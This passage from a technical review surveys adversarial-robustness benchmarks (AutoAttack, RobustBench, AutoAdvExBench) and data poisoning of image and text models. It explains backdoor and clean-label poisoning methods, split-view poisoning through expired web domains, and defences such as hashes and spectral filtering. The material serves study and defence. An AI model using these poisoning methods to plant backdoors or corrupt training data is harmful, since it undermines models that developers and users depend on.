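Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The loss is negative when the model answers correctly and positive when it is wrong. If the designer multiplies all the scores by 100, the numerator and denominator both grow by a factor of 100, so the loss stays the same.

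The new loss strengthened the attack more than the new automatic step rule did. Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The best-performing version of ordinary projected gradient descent left an average robust accuracy of 54.8%. The new step rule alone reduced this to 54.0%, the new loss alone to 50.5%, and the two together to 48.5%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models. They recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence but did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

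### How the score is computed

An image counts as robust only if the model gets it right at the start and every attack then fails on it. AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence and gives each one only the images that the earlier ones did not fool. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 unaltered images correctly:

| Attack | Images still correct if this attack runs alone | Further images fooled in sequence | Images left |
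|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90 | | 90 |
| Gradient search, usual loss | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Gradient search, second loss | 58 | 6 | 54 |
| FAB | 62 | 1 | 53 |
| Square Attack | 70 | 0 | 53 |

The robust accuracy is 53%. On its own, the second attack would fool 32 images, but the first has already fooled 26 of them. Running the four attacks separately and reporting the most damaging one would give 58%, and averaging the four results would give 62.5%. Both figures are too high, because a real attacker can use whichever attack works on each image. Carlini and colleagues express the difference as the order of two operations. The correct score takes the worst result for each image and then averages over images, while the 58% comes from averaging over images first and then taking the worst attack. Croce and colleagues cite a critique that faults an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for averaging over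 attacks.

### RobustBench

RobustBench tests published models with AutoAttack and ranks them by the results. It has separate rankings for the four tests in Bunzel's comparison (CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ budget, CIFAR-10 under an ℓ2 budget, CIFAR-100, and ImageNet). It also ranks models on naturally occurring kinds of image damage. Because that test has no attacker, the score is the average accuracy over different types and levels of damage.

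The maintainers accept a model only if:

- its gradient is not zero for most inputs;
- it gives the same output every time it receives the same image;
- it does not run an optimisation loop while classifying.

The rules exclude the kinds of design that had produced misleading results in earlier tests. Croce and colleagues concede that randomness can be useful in a defence, but they know of no standard test that works reliably on such models. However, the rules also keep some serious proposals off the leaderboard. The oscillator network of Habibi and colleagues, for example, would not qualify because its units start in random states.

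Designers also need a public paper and must give the maintainers a copy of the trained model so the maintainers can run the test themselves. Without a copy, a model can be listed only temporarily and as unverified. The test software raises a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks, which means more than 20 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Square Attack doesn't use gradients and should rarely succeed where the gradient attacks failed, so such a drop is a sign of gradient masking. The maintainers introduced the warning because of the k-winners-take-all defense.

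Anyone can submit a better attack on a listed model, so the leaderboard shows both accuracy under AutoAttack and the "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy any accepted attack has produced. It ranks models by the best known figure.

### The current standings

As of April 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ budget was the best network by Bartoldson and colleagues, described in the previous section, with a best known robust accuracy of 73.71%. The same network with MeanSparse, an operation added after training that suppresses small variations in the network's internal activity, ranked second. This version scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack that used a smooth approximation of MeanSparse reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

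Bunzel names the MeanSparse version as the most robust model, with 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. Both numbers match the leaderboard, but the first is the AutoAttack result, and Bunzel omits the adaptive one. Captions in the same paper contradict its text and are wrong according to the leaderboard. One gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust model on this test, and another gives 64% as the highest robust accuracy.

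The same thing has happened to other models that add a component to an existing robust network. The table uses results from RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and RobustBench for CIFAR-100:

| Test | Addition | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known | Original network, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse, on the network by Bartoldson and colleagues | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
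| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | A block based on differential equations, on a 2021 network | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |

Every addition seemed to improve the original network under AutoAttack but scored below it after adaptive testing. For the block based on differential equations, transferring adversarial examples made for the original network was enough to show this. These results remove the evidence that the additions helped, but they do not prove that the additions made the networks less robust, because all the figures are upper bounds.

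The 2023 network in the last row ranks first on CIFAR-100 and has a clean accuracy of 75.22%. For the other two tests, Bunzel reports top AutoAttack scores of 62.12% on ImageNet and 87.28% on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget. Both scores come from MeanSparse models, so the same caution applies.

The older methods are further down the CIFAR-10 ranking. TRADES has a robust accuracy of 53.08%, below the published 56.6%, and the original network by Mądry and colleagues has 44.04%, below the published 45.8%. Four models at the bottom, all from papers on robustness, have a robust accuracy between 0% and 1.35%, although their clean accuracy is about 89% to 94%.

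The top of the leaderboard has barely moved for two years. Bunzel notes that its most recent model dates from 2024.

### Can a fixed test stay reliable?

Once everyone uses the same attacks, a designer can keep adjusting a defence until those attacks fail. RobustBench gives this as a reason for inviting adaptive attacks. Attacks can also become too specialised. Croce and colleagues point out that researchers had repeatedly tested new attacks on the same few networks, and that on the network by Mądry and colleagues the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 points.

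Tramèr and colleagues hold that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they studied. RobustBench's maintainers agree that adaptive attacks can't be standardised, but argue that a fixed test is accurate for most models if the rules exclude those that are hard to test. The RobustBench leaderboard gives some support to both views. Of its 98 robust CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ budget, only five have a best known accuracy more than 0.2 points below their AutoAttack score. All five have an unusual component. They are the three CIFAR-10 models in the table above, one that uses k-winners-take-all, and one that mixes the outputs of two networks. For an ordinary network with adversarial training, AutoAttack seems to be close to the best attack available. However, the two accuracy figures may agree partly because nobody has tried an adaptive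 attack on most of the other models.

More ordinary models also appear to have weaknesses. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), which reviews evaluation methods and presents new testing software, describes an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The attack targets cases where one part of the loss dominates the gradient and sends the search in a poor direction. Talluri also cites a 2025 finding that TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings.

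Defences outside RobustBench's rules have done worse. Diffusion purification uses an image generator to clean each image through a random process before passing it to a classifier. Talluri reports that in 2025 Kassis and colleagues found errors in how earlier tests had calculated gradients through the generator. Some tests had also cleaned each image only once, which is a poor way to evaluate a random process. With both problems corrected, the apparent robustness collapsed, even for versions that clean an image several times and take a majority vote.

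### Newer benchmarks and automated attacks

Several recent benchmarks measure more than a single robust accuracy score. The two from 2026 discussed in the previous section, by Bunzel and by Pan and Yao, also measure the loss of clean accuracy and the resources training requires. Others test a wider range of attacks. According to Talluri, the 2023 benchmark MultiRobustBench tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Against the most damaging attack for each model, the models did worse than random guessing.

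Talluri's software tries to reduce the computation needed for testing by screening models before running the most demanding attacks. Its quick score, based on how well a network separates the classes internally, ranks models much as AutoAttack does, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of at least 0.81, so the two agree on which of two models is more robust about nine times out of ten. Talluri also reports that 92% of the configurations flagged for gradient masking did have it. That figure does not show how many masked models the screening missed, which matters more for a screening test. The quick score was developed on convolutional networks, and Talluri lists its use on other designs as an open problem.

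Earlier attempts at automation chose among known attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaced AutoAttack's hand-picked set with one that a program assembles from AutoAttack's own components. This method can find a better combination, but it can't produce a new attack for a defence that none of the components work against.

Language models can read a paper, study its code and write a new attack, which is much closer to what Tramèr and colleagues did by hand. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measure how well models do this in *AutoAdvExBench*. They started from about 612,000 papers and narrowed them to 211 that described sufficiently different defences and had public code. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours' work, often because it depended on outdated software. The final benchmark has 51 implementations from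 46 papers, plus 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. An AI agent receives the paper and the code and must produce adversarial images. Scoring is easy to automate, because a program only has to run the defended model on those images and count its mistakes.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report in the final version of their paper that their strongest combination of agents defeated 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Results on the exercises were a poor predictor of results on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 defeated similar shares of the exercises (75% and 79%), but Opus 4 defeated 30% of the real defences and Sonnet only 13%.

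The models may have seen published attacks on some of the defences during training, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help much. The team may also have run some defences with poor settings, so it does not treat a successful attack as proof that the original defence fails. The agents date from mid-2025, and current ones are far better at programming and research, so they would probably score higher than 37%. Tramèr and Carlini worked on this benchmark and had also claimed, in the 2020 paper, that adaptive attacks could not be automated. That claim no longer holds in general, at least for defences with public code.

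## How corrupted training data changes a model

Suppose a sensor takes 1,000 readings, all of them 10, and someone changes ten of them to 1,000. The mean rises from 10 to 19.9, but the median, the middle value of the ordered readings, stays at 10. The damage depends on the method as well as on the number of bad values, and the same is true when a training program fits a classifier to corrupted data.

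### Robust statistics

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay accurate when part of the data is wrong. Its standard starting point is the contamination model, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. The data come from a mixture of two distributions:

(1 − η)P + ηQ

Here P is the distribution of clean data, Q is any distribution the attacker chooses, and η is the corrupted share. However small η is, the attacker can move the mean as far as they want by making Q extreme enough. The median is much harder to move, and the attacker must corrupt half the data to move it arbitrarily far. For example, if the clean values follow a bell curve around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, an attacker who controls 10% of a large sample can shift the median by at most about 0.14. In a stronger version of the model, the attacker sees the clean data before choosing which values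 to replace, as many poisoners can.

Extreme readings affect the mean more than the median because the two estimates minimise different quantities. The mean minimises the average squared distance to the readings, so a reading's influence grows with its distance. The median minimises the average absolute distance, so a reading of 1,000 has no more influence than a reading of 11. Training also minimises an average, that of the loss, and each example affects the parameters through its gradient. An attacker who controls 1% of the examples can therefore have much more than 1% of the influence if those examples have large gradients or gradients that all point in the same direction.

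Suppose a simple classifier gives each photograph of a road sign a single score. The scores average 10 for stop signs and 20 for speed limit signs, and both sets follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 2.5. The classifier puts its boundary halfway between the two averages, at 15, and gets about 2.3% of signs wrong. An attacker then replaces 10% of the stop-sign training examples with ones that score 60. The stop-sign average rises to 15 and the boundary moves to 17.5, so the classifier now labels about 16% of speed limit signs as stop signs. With equal numbers of the two signs, its overall error rate is 8%. If it had used medians, the boundary would have moved only to about 15.2, and the error rate would have stayed near 2.3%.

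Deep networks are harder to protect this way, partly because they also learn how to compute the scores, so corrupted examples can change the scores as well as the decision boundary. Medians also give less protection when there are many measurements. If each of a photograph's 3,072 values has a standard deviation of 1, an attacker who controls 10% of the photographs can shift all 3,072 medians by 0.14 at once, a total ℓ2 distance of about 7.7.

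### The two-level objective

A poisoning attack has three steps: the attacker chooses the data, the learner trains on them, and the harm appears when people use the finished model. As an optimisation problem, it has two levels:

max over allowed S′ of H(θ(S′)), where θ(S′) minimises the average loss over S′

S′ is the corrupted training set, θ(S′) is the parameters that training on it produces, and H measures the harm. Cinà and colleagues use this form for all three kinds of poisoning and change only the definition of H. In availability poisoning, H is the average loss on ordinary inputs. In targeted poisoning, H is high if the model mislabels a chosen input but still works well on everything else. In a backdoor attack, H is high if the model mislabels inputs that contain the trigger but still works well on everything else.

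Adversarial training is also a two-level optimization problem, but its inner problem is an attack that takes only a few steps, while the inner problem in poisoning is an entire training run.

A poisoning attack is much harder to compute than a test-time attack. A test-time attacker can calculate the gradient on a finished network, but a poisoner who changes one pixel of a training image changes the updates that use that image and, through them, every later update. Finding the exact effect requires tracing it back through the whole of training, which *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes as intractable for deep networks. Approximations can also require a lot of computation. By the paper's count, one earlier method for CIFAR-10 needed as much computation as nearly 9,000 passes through the training set, while ordinary training usually takes a few hundred passes at most.

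The poisoner also has to attack a model that has not been trained yet. Training usually starts from random parameters, takes the images in random order, and randomly crops or flips them, so the poisoner can test the attack only on substitute models. Choosing which examples to corrupt is also hard. Cinà and colleagues note that even finding the best set of labels to flip is NP-hard, and that flipping labels at random can do far less damage than the best choice.

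These obstacles apply to finding the best attack, but an attacker may settle for a worse one. Many backdoor attacks use a fixed trigger and involve no optimisation. Cinà and colleagues say that such attacks need less computation but may be less effective and easier to detect.

### What changes in the model and what an observer sees

Availability poisoning moves the decision boundary across a large part of the input space, as in the example with the scores. The model then makes mistakes on many ordinary inputs, which lowers its accuracy on clean data. Vassilev and colleagues say that standard performance measures usually reveal these attacks, but that it is better to prevent the damage during training than to discover it in testing or use. The measured accuracy may also be misleading if the test images come from the same corrupted source as the training images.

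Poisoning can reduce a model's availability without causing wrong answers. Cinà and colleagues describe "sponge" poisoning, which makes a model slower to respond, so someone who monitored only accuracy would miss it.

Availability poisoning has worked well against simple models, but the evidence that it works against deep networks is weaker. According to Cinà and colleagues, the clean-label attacks that substantially lowered a deep network's accuracy required altering a large share of the training set, which few attackers could do. In 2022 they considered it an open question whether such attacks could seriously damage deep networks in practice.

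Targeted poisoning changes a model's decision boundary mainly around one or a few chosen inputs. Geiping and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a luggage scanner at a security checkpoint to classify one particular bag as safe. The corrupted training images look normal and have correct labels, and the scanner passes its tests, so nothing seems wrong until that bag arrives.

Overall accuracy is almost useless for detecting this kind of attack. On a test set of 10,000 images, one extra mistake lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, which is less than the usual difference between two training runs on clean data. The target will probably not be in the test set anyway. Some attacks are aimed at a whole subgroup, such as customers of a certain age, instead of a single input. Measuring accuracy separately for that subgroup could reveal these attacks.

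A backdoor teaches the model that a trigger predicts a certain label, and this rule overrides the rest of the image. Ordinary images do not contain the trigger, so the model classifies them much as before. Researchers therefore report both the clean accuracy and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label. A customer can measure clean accuracy but must know or guess the trigger to measure the attack success rate.

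Backdoors suit an attacker whom the victim has hired to train the model. Cinà and colleagues point out that a customer who checks accuracy before accepting a model would reject one with general damage but could accept one with a backdoor.

Looking at the training images may not help either. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected data from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisoned examples that had altered images but correct labels. Defenders therefore also use automatic filters, which the next section covers.

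### Landmark studies, 2012 to 2020

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) solved the two-level problem for a simple kind of learner. Training a support vector machine has a single best solution with known mathematical properties, so Biggio, Nelson and Laskov could calculate how changing one training example would change that solution. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that a single poisoned example raised the error rate on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%. Each training set had only 100 images, so that one example was about 1% of the data.

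According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first backdoor poisoning attack was BadNets, published by Tianyu Gu and colleagues in 2017. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a network. Their road-sign classifier worked normally on ordinary signs but classified a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed limit sign. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained the network for another task, and the trigger lowered accuracy on that task by 25% on average. BadNets assumed an attacker with a lot of power, including control of the training labels. Later studies relaxed some of these assumptions. Vassilev and colleagues describe one that used real objects such as sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition.

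A person checking the training set could catch an attack that relies on wrong labels. In 2018, Ali Shafahi and colleagues showed that targeted poisoning could work with correct labels. They mainly studied fine-tuning, in which a developer retrains part of an already trained network, often just the last layer, on new data. A single altered image was enough to make the retrained model misclassify a chosen test image, but the attack relied on the rest of the network staying nearly fixed. Cinà and colleagues report that such attacks become less effective when the attacker does not know exactly which pretrained network the victim uses, and Geiping and colleagues found that the attacks did much worse on networks trained from scratch.

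Work on backdoors took the same direction. According to Vassilev and colleagues, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than the original kind.

In 2020, Geiping and colleagues introduced gradient matching, which extended clean-label targeted poisoning to large networks trained from scratch. They replaced the two-level problem with an approximation that took about as much computation as one pass through the training set. On ImageNet, they altered 0.1% of the training images, or roughly 1,300, under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A network trained on the modified dataset misclassified a chosen, unaltered image. They describe gradient matching as the first poisoning method to cause targeted misclassification in modern networks trained from scratch on the full dataset.

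Here the attacker did not know the network's initial parameters or the order of the training images, which makes the result more convincing than most earlier ones. But the attacker did know the network's design in the main experiments, and needed the target image in advance. The attack may not work on a photo of the same object from a different angle, because that is a different input.

Researchers still use these attacks to test defences. In October 2026, Han and colleagues evaluated a new defence against seven clean-label attacks, including Shafahi's and gradient matching.

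### Who can alter web-scale datasets

All these studies assumed that the attacker could get corrupted examples into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could do that in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They found that, for $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two public collections of captioned images from the web. That is about 41,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second.

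Some publishers of image datasets release only a list of web addresses and captions, because the images take up too much storage and many raise copyright or privacy problems. Each user then downloads the images from their original sites, perhaps years later, and may not get the same images the publisher saw. Some of the listed domain names have expired, so an attacker can buy one and choose what its addresses return, which Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning.

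Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired. The share of images on expired domains ranged from 0.09% for a dataset released in 2023 to 6.48% for PubFig, a 2010 collection of photographs of public figures. But even on the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought control of about 0.1% of its images, because collecting them had taken nearly a year.

Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains for each dataset and recorded the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded the images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They returned an error message to each request, so they did not poison any data.

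"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" also tested whether corrupting a tiny share of the training images would change a model, using a private copy of LAION-400M. The test replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, which is far fewer than an attacker could have controlled for $60. It left the captions alone because a real attacker could not have changed them. A model trained on this copy misclassified the chosen images 60% of the time, though this is only a rough estimate because it comes from one trained model and ten target classes. A second test tried to make a safety filter wrongly flag a chosen image as sexual or otherwise unsafe, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

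### Integrity checks

Carlini and colleagues proposed that publishers release a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code computed from the file. Any change to the file, even to one pixel, almost certainly changes the hash. When a user downloads an image, the software computes the hash again and discards the image if the hashes do not match. Someone who later takes over a domain cannot produce a different image with the same hash.

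After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the publishers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the download requests they had seen. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but most of the popular programs for downloading them did not check the hashes, which therefore gave users of those programs no protection.

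Hash checks also reject many images that websites have harmlessly resized, compressed again or replaced with sharper copies. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a user who enforced the check would lose two thirds of the dataset. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of the images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash.

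A matching hash proves only that the image has not changed since the publisher recorded the hash. An image that was already poisoned when the publisher collected it will still pass the check. The publisher also has to compute the hash when collecting the image, before the domain can change owners.

### The present state

Some publishers have adopted the proposal. *DataComp* (2023) introduced CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion captioned images, and included a hash for each image as a "safeguard for data poisoning". But Carlini and colleagues list three datasets that were released without hashes after the first version of their paper.

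It is still common to distribute datasets as web addresses. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that anyone who wants CommonPool has to download the images from the web again. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a project that was still downloading images this way in April 2026, using img2dataset.

LAION-5B, one of the largest image datasets, is no longer available in its original form because its publisher withdrew it over concerns about child sexual abuse material. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a filtered substitute, but many of its images had also disappeared from the web. Dead links are harmless in themselves, but someone else may be able to buy a domain that has expired.

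A publisher can avoid the problem by storing the images, as *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does. This is easier when all the images are in the public domain than when some are copyrighted. It also spares the original websites repeated downloads.

There is little evidence that attackers have used this weakness. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed owners and now returned different images. They found one in Conceptual Captions, which belonged to a domain reseller and showed advertisements, and no malicious cases in a sample of LAION-400M. The search ended in 2022, and a careful attacker could have stopped serving altered images before it began. Even so, companies in a 2020 survey cited by Geiping and colleagues ranked poisoning as the most serious attack on machine learning systems.

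Text datasets are similarly exposed, which matters mainly for language models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used simulations to estimate that outsiders' comments could reach training data through about 0.13% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web.

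## Detecting corrupted data and testing the defences

A defender can act against poisoning at five points, from the collection of the training data to the use of the finished model.

| Where the defence acts | What the defender needs | What it produces | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the data's origin, before training | A trusted record, such as a list of hashes | Files that match the record | The data were clean when someone made the record |
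| On individual examples, before the final training run | The training set, often with some verified examples | A smaller training set | Corrupted examples differ measurably from clean ones |
| On the learning algorithm | Control of training | A model | Corrupted examples are few, or the network learns them differently |
| On the finished model | The parameters, usually with some clean data | A verdict on the model, or a repaired model | The backdoor leaves a recognisable mark |
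| On inputs during use | The model and each new input | A rejected or cleaned input | The model reacts unusually to the trigger |

The assumptions in the last column are hard to avoid. The taxonomy from NIST (2025) cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features. For example, if every cow in a training set stands on grass, a network may learn that grass means "cow", and the defender cannot tell from the images alone whether an attacker arranged this.

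The hash checks described in the previous section address the data's origin. NIST also suggests access controls, and integrity checks on a dataset after cleaning to detect later tampering. These measures matter most for targeted poisoning, which is especially hard to stop by other means.

### Filtering with spectral signatures

Nelson and colleagues proposed an early filter for spam training data. It adds each example to the training set in turn and rejects it if the model's accuracy falls. This takes a lot of computation and works poorly against backdoors and targeted poisoning, which barely change accuracy.

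Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for traces of a backdoor inside the network instead. Their method has seven steps:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Take the images of one class and record the network's activity in a late layer for each image x. This list of numbers, R(x), is the image's representation.
3. Subtract the class average, R̄, from each representation.
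4. Find the direction v in which the results vary most, using a standard matrix calculation called singular value decomposition.
5. Score each image by how far it lies from the average along that direction: score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
6. Remove the images with the highest scores. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the defender expects.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for the other classes, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

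Suppose an attacker adds pictures of cars, each with a small mark, to the class "cat". The mark reliably predicts the label, so training strengthens the network's response to it, and the marked images end up far from the real cats in the late layer. In one such test, the largest singular value, which measures the variation along v, rose from 1,017 for cats alone to 1,884 with the poisoned images, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poisoned images, because ordinary photographs differ too much from one another.

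Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000. The method usually removed all or nearly all of them. In the worst case for their main network, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. A network trained on clean data gave the attacker's label for 1.2% of the same test images.

The method can discard a lot of good data. A defender who allows for 500 poisoned images would remove 750 from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in total, of which at least 7,000 would be clean.

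Tran and colleagues also proved when this kind of filtering works. If poisoned images make up a share η of a class, and neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction, the groups are separable when the distance between their averages satisfies

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/η

With η = 10%, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart, and with η = 1%, about 24.5σ. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, but the formula shows why a small number of poisoned images is harder to find. The condition is only sufficient, so the filter may also work when the groups are closer together.

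The defence *SCRUB-FL* (June 2026) still uses a version of this score. However, NIST reports that spectral signatures failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. Such filters work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data.

### Filters and attackers who expect them

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five common filters for availability poisoning. Each filter removed examples that were unusual by a different measure, such as distance from the class average, distance from the nearest neighbours, or poor fit to a trained model. The filters stopped all the existing attacks tested, but new attacks designed to evade them got past all five. On one spam dataset, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 3% to 24% despite the filters.

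The tests used linear classifiers and assumed a powerful attacker who knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. Even so, they show that earlier tests had made the filters look more effective than they were, much as tests with fixed attacks had done for defences against adversarial examples. Koh and colleagues explain that anomaly detectors suit errors that arise independently, such as random sensor faults, whereas an attacker can coordinate all the corrupted examples.

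### A filter that starts from known poison

Many newer defences compare the training data with a set of examples the defender believes are clean. According to Han and colleagues, published methods assume between 100 and 10,000 such examples. They cite tests of five of these defences in which performance collapsed when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned.

Their own method, SAGE, needs far fewer examples but requires some that are known to be poisoned. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, the defender had 22 verified images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, measures how similar each remaining image x is to each verified image xⱼ. The estimated probability that x is poisoned is a weighted average:

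p(x) = Σ wⱼgⱼ / Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(τ · similarity(x, xⱼ))

Here gⱼ is 1 if the verified image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes every image that scores 0.5 or more, which happens when the image resembles the two poisoned images closely enough that they carry at least as much total weight as the 20 clean ones. An image equally similar to all 22 would score 2/22, or about 0.09.

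Han and colleagues poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images with three targeted clean-label attacks. In every setting, the filter SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, about a third to a half of which were clean. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% with SAGE. Against one attack, a rival filter called EPIC also lowered the success rate to 5%, but it discarded more than 20,000 images, while SAGE discarded about 900.

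Clean accuracy fell by up to 5.1 percentage points after filtering, but the loss of the removed images was probably not the main cause. In the setting with the largest drop, another filter removed only about 205 images, yet the network trained on the remaining data was no more accurate. The networks trained after filtering may have differed from the undefended ones in some other way.

Results against backdoors were weaker. SAGE cut the success rates of four clean-label attacks from about 90–94% to between 13% and 46%. One competing method did better against all four, but its clean accuracy was only 46% to 55%.

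A defender may struggle to obtain the two poisoned examples. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an expert checking at random would have to examine about 200 on average to find two, and would have to recognise them as poisoned. Han and colleagues assume that the verified labels are correct and that other poisoned images resemble the known ones. They did not test SAGE against poisoned images designed to evade it.

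### Defences during training

A defender who controls training can limit the influence of corrupted examples without identifying them. NIST lists several methods, including ignoring the examples with the largest losses, and training several models on different parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote. Differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one example can affect the model, also gives some protection but can reduce accuracy.

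Koh and colleagues found that poisoned examples do not always have a large loss on the poisoned model, so ignoring large losses does not always help. They also found that a stronger penalty on large parameters can make a model easier to poison, although it seems a natural safeguard. The penalty leaves the model less able to fit the few corrupted examples separately from the rest.

Other methods use the speed of learning to detect poisoned examples. A network often learns the simple link between a trigger and a label before it learns to recognise objects, so the loss on poisoned examples falls unusually early. One such method, ABL, sets aside the examples that seem to follow this pattern and later trains the network to forget them. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, shows how much this depends on the attack. When one attack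 poisoned 10% of the data, all 500 examples that ABL set aside were poisoned, but when it poisoned 5%, all 500 were clean.

### Inspecting models and screening inputs

Someone who downloads a finished model may have no access to its training data. One way to check the model for a backdoor is trigger reconstruction, which searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the same label to many different images. Neural Cleanse, an early example, repeats the search for every label. If one label needs an unusually small pattern compared with the others, the model may have a backdoor. NIST notes that these methods generally assume a fixed trigger, so triggers that vary with the image are harder to find.

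A second option is to examine the parameters directly. The defender trains a classifier on many models, some with backdoors and some without, and uses it to check new models for backdoors. This can take thousands of training runs, and the new models have to be similar to the ones the classifier was trained on.

If a model has a backdoor, the defender can remove the internal units that seem to respond to the trigger, or continue training on clean data. The defender can also train a new model to imitate the old one on clean inputs, hoping that the backdoor does not carry over.

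Input screening leaves the backdoor in place and aims to block inputs that would activate it. The STRIP method blends each input with other images and checks whether the model's prediction changes. The prediction should vary for an ordinary photograph, so if it stays the same, a trigger may be overriding the rest of the image. This check can't be expected to catch targeted poisoning, which uses no trigger.

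### Why poisoning results are hard to compare

RobustBench can attack a single trained network on 10,000 test images. A targeted poisoning test usually produces only one result per trained network, which is whether the network misclassified the chosen image, so each new trial requires another training run. If an attack works half the time, testing it on 100 networks gives an estimated success rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Reducing that error to 1 point would take 2,500 networks.

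Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that researchers had tested attacks in very different ways, often with 50 trials or fewer. They reproduced four attacks in close to their original settings, with success rates of 69% to 92%, then changed one part of the setup at a time. When they added the standard random crops and flips to the training images, one attack's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19%. Flipping the target image horizontally reduced the first attack's success rate to 7%. Success rates also changed with the size of the training set even when the poisoned share stayed at 1%, so the share alone is a poor basis for comparing attacks.

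Their benchmark fixes the datasets, the number of poisoned images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It chooses target images at random and uses the same ones for every attack. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time and the other five attacks less than 3%. The order changed on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. With 250 poisoned images, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 2.3% on CIFAR-10, while gradient matching succeeded 32% of the time.

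Researchers still use this benchmark, but results that follow its protocol are not fully comparable. Han and colleagues followed it in 2026 and reported that gradient matching succeeded 75% of the time on undefended CIFAR-10 networks, with the same budget and number of poisoned images. Their attacker knew the design of the victim's network, while Schwarzschild and colleagues averaged over three designs, two of which the attacker had not seen. This probably explains much of the difference between their results.

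### Current benchmarks for backdoors

The benchmark by Wu and colleagues provides code for 20 backdoor attacks and 32 defences, a public leaderboard and a collection of downloadable trained models. Their 2024 paper tests 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defences, using four datasets, four network designs and five poisoning shares from 0.1% to 10%. It reports results for 11,492 of the 15,360 possible combinations.

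They score a defence by how much it lowers the attack success rate (ASR) and the clean accuracy (CA):

score = (max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in CA) + 1) / 2

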